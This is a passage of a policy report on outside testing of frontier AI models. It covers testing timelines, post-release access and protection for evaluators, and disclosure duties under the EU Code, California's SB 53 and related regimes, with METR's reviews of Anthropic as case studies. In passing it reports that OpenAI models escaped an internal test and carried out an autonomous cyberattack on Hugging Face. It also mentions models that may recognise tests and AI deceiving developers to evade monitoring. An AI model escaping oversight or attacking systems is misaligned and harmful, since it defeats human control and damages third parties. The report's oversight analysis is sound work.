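|---|---|---|
| The Code | Before the model goes on the EU market and again after material changes, unless an exemption applies | At least 20 business days, given as an example |
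| Executive Order 14409 | Before release to trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days |
| Seoul commitments | Risk assessment before deployment; outside results considered as appropriate | Not specified |
| US and UK agreements | Before or after release, by arrangement | No announced minimum |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No date for a test; report due by deployment | Not specified |

### How long evaluators have had

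In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI responded that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process. The same month, METR said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. Apollo Research later had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about a quarter of the time the Code gives as an example.

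These cases are a selective sample, since evaluators have more reason to mention a short test than one that gave them enough time. They also predate the AI Office's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026. Still, they show that leading developers were willing to release models after outside tests much shorter than four weeks.

The GPT-5.6 case shows how a government can gain time for testing by delaying a launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June 2026, the administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the public release followed on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that the preview was limited to allow for capability assessments. It gave the government nine business days, counting any holidays. The government may have had longer, because OpenAI had shown it the model's capabilities before the preview. But OpenAI's partners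 were using the model while officials assessed it, whereas the order envisages government access before partners get the model.

The export controls on Anthropic's models show that acting after release is more disruptive than acting before it. The controls shut down the models for 19 days, according to De Mooy, and customers lost a product they had already built into their work. A delay of the same length before release would have cost Anthropic sales but would not have interrupted anyone's business.

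One government's review can also reduce the time another has for testing. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Under this policy, if a company launches as soon as the US tests end, the UK institute has no time to test the model before release, even if the company is willing to let it.

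The same sequence of testing could affect the Code's timetable. The executive order describes trusted partners as organisations that get early access to promote innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which doesn't seem to include independent evaluators. But if the unpublished framework also made evaluators wait for the American review to finish, a full 30-day review would have to start by 2 January 2027 for the European test to start on 1 February. The company would then need a nearly finished model two months before its launch.

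### What a short test can miss

Testers who are short of time are more likely to underestimate a model's dangers than to overestimate them, because most mistakes in their early prompts and tools lower the model's score. They find these mistakes by reading records of what the model did, then fix them and run the test again. If each round takes four business days, testers with 20 days can complete five rounds, while those with five days can complete only one and have to report the uncorrected score.

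A short test can therefore support a positive finding better than a negative one. If a model writes a working exploit on the second day, that finding stands even if testing ends that afternoon. Failure to write one in two days is much weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or the model may have recognised the test, as Apollo thought possible with Sonnet 4.5. With another few weeks, Apollo could have built more realistic scenarios and checked whether the low rates of deception held up.

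More computing power solves only part of the problem. A tester can run 1,000 short questions at once, but can't repair a faulty tool before seeing how it failed. Automation helps with both tasks, so OpenAI's argument about efficiency is somewhat persuasive, though less so for studies with human participants and for new tests.

Developers' strongest argument for short tests is the pace of releases. GPT-6 Sol and Luna launched publicly 75 days after GPT-5.6, and a test of 20 business days would take up more than a third of that interval. Testing early snapshots of each model and letting minor updates rely on earlier results would ease the time pressure. The case for a rushed test is weakest for a major new model, because earlier results are least informative there.

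The safety margin that the Code requires should also be wider after a short test, much as it is when there is no outside evaluation. A company that allowed five days of testing should therefore set a lower maximum score than it would have after a thorough test.

### Internal use before release

All these timetables leave out much of the period when a model may already be dangerous. Developers use new models to write code, run experiments and help train other models before releasing them to customers. If staff in the calendar example began using the model on 1 December 2026, they would have been using it for two months before the outside evaluators started work.

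On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test. A testing deadline just before public release might not have brought in outside evaluators before that attack.

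The Code covers a company's internal use of its models but doesn't require outside evaluators for it. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with a model's development or use only if it judges the risks acceptable, and the glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself. The AI Act's recital 97 excludes models used for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer whose internal model writes most of the code for its products might find it harder to rely on that exclusion, though this is untested.

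SB 53 is more explicit about internal use. A large developer's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state therefore gets some information about models the public can't yet use, but the developer can do all the testing itself.

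The Seoul promise to assess risks during training can also cover internal models, but only as each company considers appropriate. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the cyber threshold. The developer has no deadline for asking, and the 30-day access period has little effect on a model it never intends to share.

Anthropic has voluntarily gone further. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would delay the release of its latest model by six weeks and limit staff use while it improved its safeguards (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That delay doesn't amount to a six-week outside test. Anthropic has also embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which is more relevant to when testing happens because they can start work before the company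 sets a launch date.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. That is half as long as the Code's example for an outside evaluation, but the Code leaves checks at this stage to the companies themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that Congress could let the US centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can shorten the wait or end the evaluators' access at any time, unless its contracts with them prevent it.

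## Access after release and protection for evaluators who publish

Once a model is on the market, outsiders can study it in real use without a launch deadline. But ordinary customers can use only the product with its safeguards on, and may lose their accounts for probing those safeguards. Measure 3.5 of the Code gives some independent evaluators deeper access after release and limits how a company can respond when they publish their findings.

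The measure mainly covers how a signatory monitors its own released models. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, including collecting users' feedback, paying rewards for reported flaws and watching online forums for signs of misuse. A signatory must consider these methods but can choose among them. It must also give outside evaluators access, which is a separate requirement that its own monitoring can't replace.

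### What the evaluators get

A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, with its chain of thought if available.

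The most capable version of a model may differ from one risk to another. If a company sells a coding version that is best at cyberattacks and a general version that is better at virology, it would have to give cyber evaluators access to the first and biologists access to the second.

The list is shorter than the one for tests before release, leaving out activations, gradients, logits and engineering help. "Free" most naturally means that the company waives its usual charges. That would save an evaluator the $40,000 in model fees from the earlier example based on Mythos 5.2, but the evaluator would still pay its own staff.

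A signatory can provide access through an API (a connection that lets a program send prompts to the model), on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's weights. Published weights allow the deepest tests, including fine-tuning, but evaluators need their own computers to run the model. A university group that couldn't afford the computers could reasonably object that published weights alone did not give it adequate free access.

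Under the Code, post-market monitoring lasts until the company withdraws the model from the market. The Code doesn't specify how long each evaluator keeps access, but a company that closed its programme after a month would miss the effects of tools it added later.

A model that is similarly safe or safer for a given risk is also exempt from external evaluation after release, so one mistaken comparison can remove the outside checks both before and after release. A company that fails to find evaluators is excused only from the test before release, so outsiders can still examine its model later under Measure 3.5.

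### How a company chooses them

Signatories must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, so researchers should be able to apply without waiting for an invitation.

The number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security measures can differ for the three kinds of access. In a hypothetical case, a company might give 40 teams access to the released version, 15 access to its chain of thought and four access to the helpful-only version. The Code gives no minimum. Stricter rules for the helpful-only version make sense for security, but they also mean that few people can check how dangerous the model is without its safeguards.

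After release, the company may store and analyse the evaluators' results, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It may not train its models on the inputs or outputs without permission. Before release, it needs permission even to store or analyse them. The looser rule lets a company fix a flaw while the evaluator is still writing the report. Users benefit from the quick fix, but other researchers may then be unable to reproduce the finding.

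### The promise not to retaliate

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Legal retaliation would include suing an evaluator for breaking the terms of use, and technical retaliation would include closing its account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
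2. They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not intentionally use their access in a way that puts the public at significant risk.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat.
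5. They follow the company's public procedure for responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities.

The word "intentionally" in the first three conditions protects evaluators who make honest mistakes, so one who accidentally crashes a service by sending too many prompts at once should keep the protection. The third condition is the most likely to cause disputes, because a good test of a helpful-only version may involve deliberately producing something dangerous. A working exploit that never leaves an isolated computer shouldn't count as a significant public risk, but the Code doesn't name anyone to settle such disagreements.

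The fifth condition gives the company some control, since the company writes the procedure. But under the Code, the procedure must bar the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The company can ask for longer only if this is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

The promise doesn't clearly cover indirect pressure. A company could decline to renew an evaluator's access, or stop hiring it for other work, and give an unrelated reason. Under California's SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The Code has no such rule for evaluators, who would have to find evidence of the company's motives.

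Evaluators would also be wise to have the promise written into their access agreements. Signatories make the promise to help show the AI Office that they comply with the AI Act, and an evaluator that isn't a party to the Code may find it hard to enforce that promise in court.

### A finding reported on 12 April 2027

Suppose the model from the earlier calendar goes on sale on 1 March 2027. An evaluator with access under Measure 3.5 finds a way past its cyber safeguards and reports it to the company on Monday 12 April. Four weeks later, the same evaluator reports a separate flaw. The table ignores public holidays and assumes the company uses the full 30 business days.

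| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 April | The company learns of the first flaw |
| 10 May | The company learns of the second flaw |
| 24 May | Thirtieth business day after the first report |
| 25 May | The evaluator can publish the first flaw |
| 21 June | Thirtieth business day after the second report |
| 22 June | The evaluator can publish the second flaw |

The 30 business days start when the company learns of the finding, so it can't gain time by taking two weeks to reply or by disputing the result. The evaluator can publish on 25 May even if the company hasn't fixed the flaw. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company's procedure can allow earlier publication.

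Public holidays could move these dates slightly. Ascension Day and Whit Monday both fall between the first report and 24 May, so a company using the Belgian calendar would set the date for the first flaw at 27 May. A good disclosure procedure would specify whose holidays count, which the Code's safety chapter doesn't do.

The first finding would come out 85 days after the model's release. At the recent pace of releases, the company might be selling a successor by then. The finding would still be useful if the successor had the same flaw or the older model remained on sale.

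The exception for serious risks has no time limit. If the evaluator had found a simple prompt that made the model give reliable help with a biological weapon, few people would want the prompt published on 25 May. But the evaluator could still publish a summary saying that the safeguards had failed, how often, and how much expertise the attack required. A company that blocked the whole report would have to argue that even this summary materially increased the risk, which would usually be much harder than making that argument about the prompt.

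### What signatories have published

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic do not appear to set out selection criteria or an access programme under Measure 3.5 in their main public documents on these subjects. All three describe other ways for outsiders to contribute.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it follows the Code, says OpenAI "may solicit" input from independent evaluators when it assesses risks or decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't commit it to doing so. The lack of a commitment matters most for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers many of those risks easier to address by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. If so, outsiders would need access after release to check OpenAI's work on that risk.

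OpenAI gives outside testers access to its models before release. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups tested early versions of GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and planning laboratory work.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June lists four monitoring methods the company may use: user feedback, reporting channels, incident forms, and searches of forums and software repositories. All four come from the Code's list of examples, and none gives an evaluator access to a model. Yet xAI reported in a survey that it had given outside testers, whom it didn't name, access to a helpful-only or base model with no filters (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). Technical obstacles are therefore probably not what prevents xAI from offering similar access after release.

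Anthropic comes closest, at least in the variety of its programmes. As of July 2026 it was paying rewards for finding flaws in its filters, giving some researchers free credits and accepting reports of safety problems by email. Security professionals can also apply to use some models for legitimate work that its cyber safeguards would otherwise restrict. That scheme is for people who want to use the model, though, and an evaluator studying its dangers may need a version with even fewer safeguards.

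OpenAI and Anthropic both have public disclosure policies, which could serve as the procedure in the fifth condition. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page directs people who want to report a security incident to its policy, and Anthropic's policy is for security-related vulnerabilities. Neither company's description mentions the limit of 30 business days. It is unclear whether the policies would cover a finding that a model is dangerously good at virology, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

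These documents don't show what other signatories, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, have done. A company might have arranged access privately, but that wouldn't meet its duty to publish criteria. Soon after the Code came out, the European Commission acknowledged that signatories might need time to implement it fully. That was a fair excuse for delay in 2025, but it is much weaker in December 2026.

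The duty is also easy to notice. METR (2025) published a free template for a company's safety framework, with a separate heading for independent external assessors under post-market monitoring. Regulators seem to have put at least some of their effort into monitoring that a company can do without outsiders. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office explained at a July 2026 meeting with signatories how analysing the use of a released model can support monitoring.

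### Seoul, the institutes and the state laws

In the text AGORA reproduces, the Seoul companies promised "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Unlike Measure 3.5, this promise covers any outsider who finds a problem, whether or not a company selected them. But it includes no terms of access and no protection from retaliation. A company can keep the promise with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) mentions one that protects its training systems and technical secrets. Such a programme can prevent theft without revealing anything about the model's capabilities.

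According to NIST, the US centre's agreements of May 2026 cover assessment before and after release. Government testers can buy access to a public model like anyone else, so these agreements are most useful for testing versions with fewer safeguards. NIST's announcement doesn't give the centre a right to publish by a certain date, and the centre had stopped publishing its research by November, so the public may never learn of a flaw it finds. The UK institute can also test public models without an agreement, but it needs the developer's consent for deeper testing.

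The whistleblower rules in California's *SB 53* (2025) protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a serious danger. The rules do not cover outside researchers. They also do not protect publication, so an employee who posted the same information online would have to rely on other protections.

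Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office doesn't have to review their reports. Most evaluators' findings wouldn't qualify as critical safety incidents. Three of the four types involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, unless an evaluation was designed to provoke the deception. Getting past a model's safeguards without hurting anyone, for example, wouldn't qualify.

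It is unclear whether New York's RAISE Act does more for outside researchers than California's law, but the two laws are similar, so there is little reason to expect that it does.

### Researchers whom nobody selected

Before the Code, even well-meaning researchers took a risk when they tested commercial models. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), drew on a review of seven companies' policies and found their rules for independent evaluation inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Researchers had to wait for access programmes that didn't respond or risk losing their accounts. Measure 3.5 would solve this problem for the evaluators a signatory chooses, but it would do much less for everyone else.

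| Person | Protection under the Code's promise | Protection under SB 53's whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Independent university team selected by a signatory | Yes, if it meets the five conditions | No |
| Independent researcher with an ordinary account | Probably not | No |
| Researcher testing a model from Meta, which has not signed | No | No |
| Outside evaluator embedded in a signatory's offices | Unclear if the access isn't under Measure 3.5 | Probably not |
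| Signatory's own safety staff | No, though the Code treats non-retaliation against staff as a sign of a healthy risk culture | Yes, for reports to authorities and certain colleagues |

The Code's promise of protection most likely covers only evaluators who received access under the measure, because it comes directly after the rules on selection and refers to "the independent external evaluators". A researcher with an ordinary account could argue that she fits the Code's definition of the people it protects because she is independent and external, but she would be unwise to rely on that broader reading.

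Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* calls for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions of the Code. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do research in good faith. The Code's five conditions could form the basis of one for all researchers, since they depend on what researchers do rather than who selected them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an access programme mediated by an independent body, which would reduce a company's power to turn away its critics.

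The main objection to a general safe harbour is that a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal. Both may send the same prompts, and a company that waited for an explanation could let a real attack continue. The company could instead suspend the account at once, restore it when the researcher reports the finding and shows that she met the conditions, and promise not to sue. She would lose access for a while, but she wouldn't face the threat of a lawsuit or a permanent ban.

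## What must be reported about outside evaluations, and to whom

Outside evaluators normally give their findings to the developer, but how much a regulator or the public sees depends on the regime. Suppose, for example, that an independent firm tests the model due for release on 1 March 2027 for cyber offence. The firm has 20 business days and a helpful-only version of the model. The model completes 34% of the exploit-writing tasks. The testers also find a way around its filters, and the developer fixes the flaw. The firm writes a 60-page report recommending a two-week delay so that it can retest the filters, but the developer releases the model on schedule.

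### What the AI Office receives

If the developer has signed the Code, it must cover this test in its Model Report. Samwald and colleagues spread the relevant duties over Measures 7.2 to 7.4. Together they would give the AI Office:

- an account of how the developer decided to release the model, including whether and how the firm's findings informed the decision (Measure 7.2);
- all test results relevant to the risk, an explanation of how the testers ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3);
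- a description of the access and other resources that the firm had (Measure 7.3);
- the firm's own report, if available, and the reason for choosing that firm (Measure 7.4).

The first item is the awkward one for this developer, which doesn't have to follow the firm's advice but must explain what part the firm's input played in the decision. The developer must also separately justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. With the firm's report attached, the AI Office could see that the testers had wanted to retest the filters.

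The developer might not attach the report, though. Measure 7.4 covers "any available reports", and only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The Code doesn't require evaluators to write a report, so a firm could present its findings in a meeting and leave nothing to attach. A developer could also point to a strict confidentiality clause in its own contract with the firm. That would be a poor excuse, because a developer can waive confidentiality that exists for its own benefit, but the measure doesn't rule it out. The developer would still have to give the AI Office the 34% score, since Measure 7.3 covers all relevant results, but the AI Office might not receive the firm's interpretation of the score or its advice to wait.

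Under the Code, the developer can either describe the outside firm's access or arrange for the firm to send that information directly to the AI Office. If the firm reports directly, it could describe problems such as losing a week to a faulty connection in its own words. But the developer chooses who reports, and a developer that gave poor access would have little reason to choose the firm.

A signatory that used no outside evaluator must justify this in the Model Report. If it relied on the similarly-safe exemption, it must show how both the reference model and the new model meet the criteria. If it found nobody qualified, it must show that it met the conditions that apply when a search fails.

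The developer may not redact the Model Report it gives the AI Office unless national security laws require it to. This exception could matter for American companies, because some of the US centre's testing takes place in classified environments. A developer might be unable to share those results with the AI Office even if they were its most worrying. Small and medium-sized signatories may give less detail. The Code sometimes allows a signatory to file its full report late. The signatory must still explain at once how outside findings affected its decision, but it can send the evaluator's report later.

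The AI Office can ask for more information afterwards, and signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If five random samples aren't enough to judge a test, the AI Office can request more.

### What the Code gives the public

The public gets far less information. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it needn't publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

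The summary doesn't have to mention outside evaluators. The developer in the example could write only that the model has significant cyber capabilities and that its filters reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Readers wouldn't learn that an outside firm had tested the model or that it had advised waiting.

The developer is also the first to judge whether a summary is necessary. There is a good argument that a new flagship model usually needs one, because companies that build products on the model also have to assess its risks and can't see the Model Report. A developer could reply that the AI Office's review is enough. The AI Office can't simply publish the full report instead, because the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply.

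Evaluators may therefore be the public's best source. Measure 7.4 lets them keep control over the publication of their findings when a signatory gives their reports to the AI Office, but it doesn't give them a right to publish if their contracts forbid it. Measure 3.5 normally prevents a company from holding up publication for more than 30 business days, but it covers access after release, so an evaluator who tests a model only before release should negotiate a similar clause.

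### One clause in California and New York

California requires less detail but makes the disclosure public. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the other steps it took under its safety framework, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer can put these summaries in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

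The developer in the example could write, "An outside firm tested the model for cyber risks before release." This leaves out the firm's name, how much time and access it had, what it found and what it recommended. A developer with no outside evaluators could write, "We used no third-party evaluators."

The law doesn't define "extent", and whether eleven words are enough depends on what it means. The word suggests that a developer must say how much the outsiders did, such as which risks they tested and how much of the testing they handled. A developer that called a two-day check "extensive" would also risk breaking the law's ban on materially misleading statements. But even if the law requires that detail, the developer wouldn't have to name the firm. A statement like xAI's survey answer, which mentioned outside testers without naming them, would probably be enough.

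The 34% score might become public another way, because the developer has to summarise the results of the risk assessments it conducted under its own framework. The testing firm's main results belong in that summary if the framework makes outside testing part of those assessments, but probably don't if it counts only in-house tests. A developer can therefore reduce what it has to disclose by promising less in its framework, although it also has to publish the framework, including its approach to using third parties.

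The law lets developers redact information from these documents where necessary:

- to protect their trade secrets;
- to protect their cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with federal or state law.

A developer can redact without anyone's approval, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full text for five years. These conditions are reasonable, but they apply only to information that was in the document, so a developer that never mentions the firm's recommendation leaves no visible gap and has nothing to explain.

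New York's RAISE Act will require the same kind of disclosure from 1 January 2027. Developers will probably write one document for both states.

Some reports in California are also confidential. The summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers write these summaries themselves and don't have to include an outside evaluator's report.

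| Fact about the invented test | AI Office, under the Code | Public, under the Code | Public, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the model | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Name of the firm | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| Access and resources | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| 34% exploit score | Yes | At most a high-level description | In summary, if the test was part of the framework's assessments |
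| Advice to delay release | Yes, if the firm's report is available | Optional | Optional |

### The Seoul commitments and the institutes' record

The Seoul companies promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing their models. They may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets more than the benefit justifies. They should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". An American developer could send the firm's 60 pages to the US centre and give the public a single sentence, much as it could in California.

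The announcements of the US and UK testing agreements don't commit the institutes to publish their findings, but the institutes have published some. They issued joint reports on their late-2024 tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The UK institute has since published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and its case study on sabotage. A report on trends helps people follow the field, but a customer deciding whether to use a particular model needs the results for that model.

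In August 2026 Congress began asking why the US centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. This was two months before the press reported the plan to move senior officials to the White House. By 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press story gives no official reason.

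Some of the centre's work has still come out in other forms. Scale AI released the DualChem chemistry questions it had developed with the centre, and NIST issued guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users do dangerous things, but neither is a report by the centre on a particular model. Without published results, the centre's count of more than 40 evaluations mostly shows how much testing it did. While the centre isn't publishing reports, the only public account of a government test may be the one in the developer's system card.

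### What companies and evaluators have disclosed in 2026

Some disclosures since January 2026 go well beyond what California requires. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names METR as an outside evaluator and describes the evidence METR used, so readers can judge how much weight to give METR's agreement.

OpenAI's statement that outside testers had confirmed its safeguard fix for GPT-5.5 is harder to judge, because readers can't learn from it alone who the testers were, how long they spent or what they tried.

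A separate report by the evaluator is better still, because a company can describe a critical review accurately and still leave a misleading impression. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from such automation. METR agreed but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

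METR objected mainly to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also argued that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone.

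The summary "METR reviewed this section and agreed that the risk was very low" would have been true and would probably have satisfied SB 53. But readers would not have learned from it that METR thought the evidence inadequate.

METR published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's original report and one of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommends the original review, so readers can still see what was wrong with the first report. Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

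METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) went further on that point. METR had the unredacted report on Opus 4.6, and its review covers the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. This check is useful because readers of a redacted document can't tell whether the company has removed confidential information or something embarrassing.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, so that it could assess whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report. METR found that none of the redacted information was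 important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Meta took part even though it hasn't signed the Code.

| Subject of the disclosure | Outside evaluator | What the evaluator examined | Evaluator's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | METR | Ability to automate AI research | Described in Anthropic's system card |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | METR | Anthropic's unredacted risk report | Published by METR |
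| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | METR | Section on automated research and development | Published by METR in two versions |
| Internal models at four companies | METR | Risk of harm by AI agents within the companies | Published by METR, with the companies approving private evidence |

METR appears in every row partly because, unusually, it publishes its reviews and explains what companies withheld. The table is not a representative sample of all outside testing.

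### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The arrangement worked less well for readers in November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself.

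Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence METR could publish included an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

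METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the causes are additive, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help and at twice the old rate with it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The index is the part of the case that outsiders can examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help its competitors speed up. Redactions were almost inevitable on this subject, since good evidence about why one company's research is speeding up also shows competitors how to speed up theirs.

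Under their agreement, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent omission, because readers know where the gaps are. But readers still can't check the findings, and METR acknowledged that they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

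The redactions matter most where the public evidence is ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Whether such bottlenecks exist largely determines whether a doubled pace will level off or keep rising. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

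A second METR publication from the same day shows what an outsider can notice by reading the private version of a document. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

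The Code might not have required Anthropic to give METR's full assessment to a regulator. Measure 7.4 covers reports by evaluators who tested a model under Appendix 3.5, but METR was studying the pace of a company's research. Anthropic would have to give the AI Office some related information in its Model Reports, such as how it uses a model to develop others and an outline of how it plans to use AI to improve the model over the next six months. To get the rest, the AI Office would have to use its powers to request information.

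### Confidential candour and public scrutiny

The case for confidential reporting is that companies will write down more if competitors and criminals can't read it. A regulator needs to know exactly how testers got around a filter, but publishing those details would help people who want to misuse the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar argument for giving evaluators deep access and letting them publish evidence and conclusions on the public's behalf. It gives computing and training information as examples of what the company can't share. A developer required to publish every document might also commission fewer of them.

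But a confidential report has few readers, and they can make mistakes that nobody else can notice. If the AI Office accepted a weak staff survey as good evidence, no outside statistician could point out the mistake. The public also can't tell whether the AI Office read a report carefully, or whether a developer ignored its evaluator's advice.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of "verifying" a company's safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Accountants can certify a company's books in private because they broadly agree on how to check them. AI evaluators still have to work out their standards, and they can't do that if they have to take one another's judgments on trust.

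This argument seems strongest for loss of control, where evaluation methods are least settled and the evidence is less likely to help an attacker. Confidentiality is easier to defend for biological weapons, because the details of a successful test can be dangerous.

Much of the conflict is avoidable, because many useful facts about an evaluation aren't secret. Publishing the evaluator's name, the dates of the test, the level of access and whether the evaluator agreed with the company would be of little help to competitors or criminals. Neither the Code nor SB 53 expressly requires a developer to publish any of these facts. A rule requiring their publication could leave the sensitive details with the regulator, and it would have made the disagreement in the invented example public.

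The British Parliament is now exploring whether elected politicians can also receive a confidential copy. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about METR's assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

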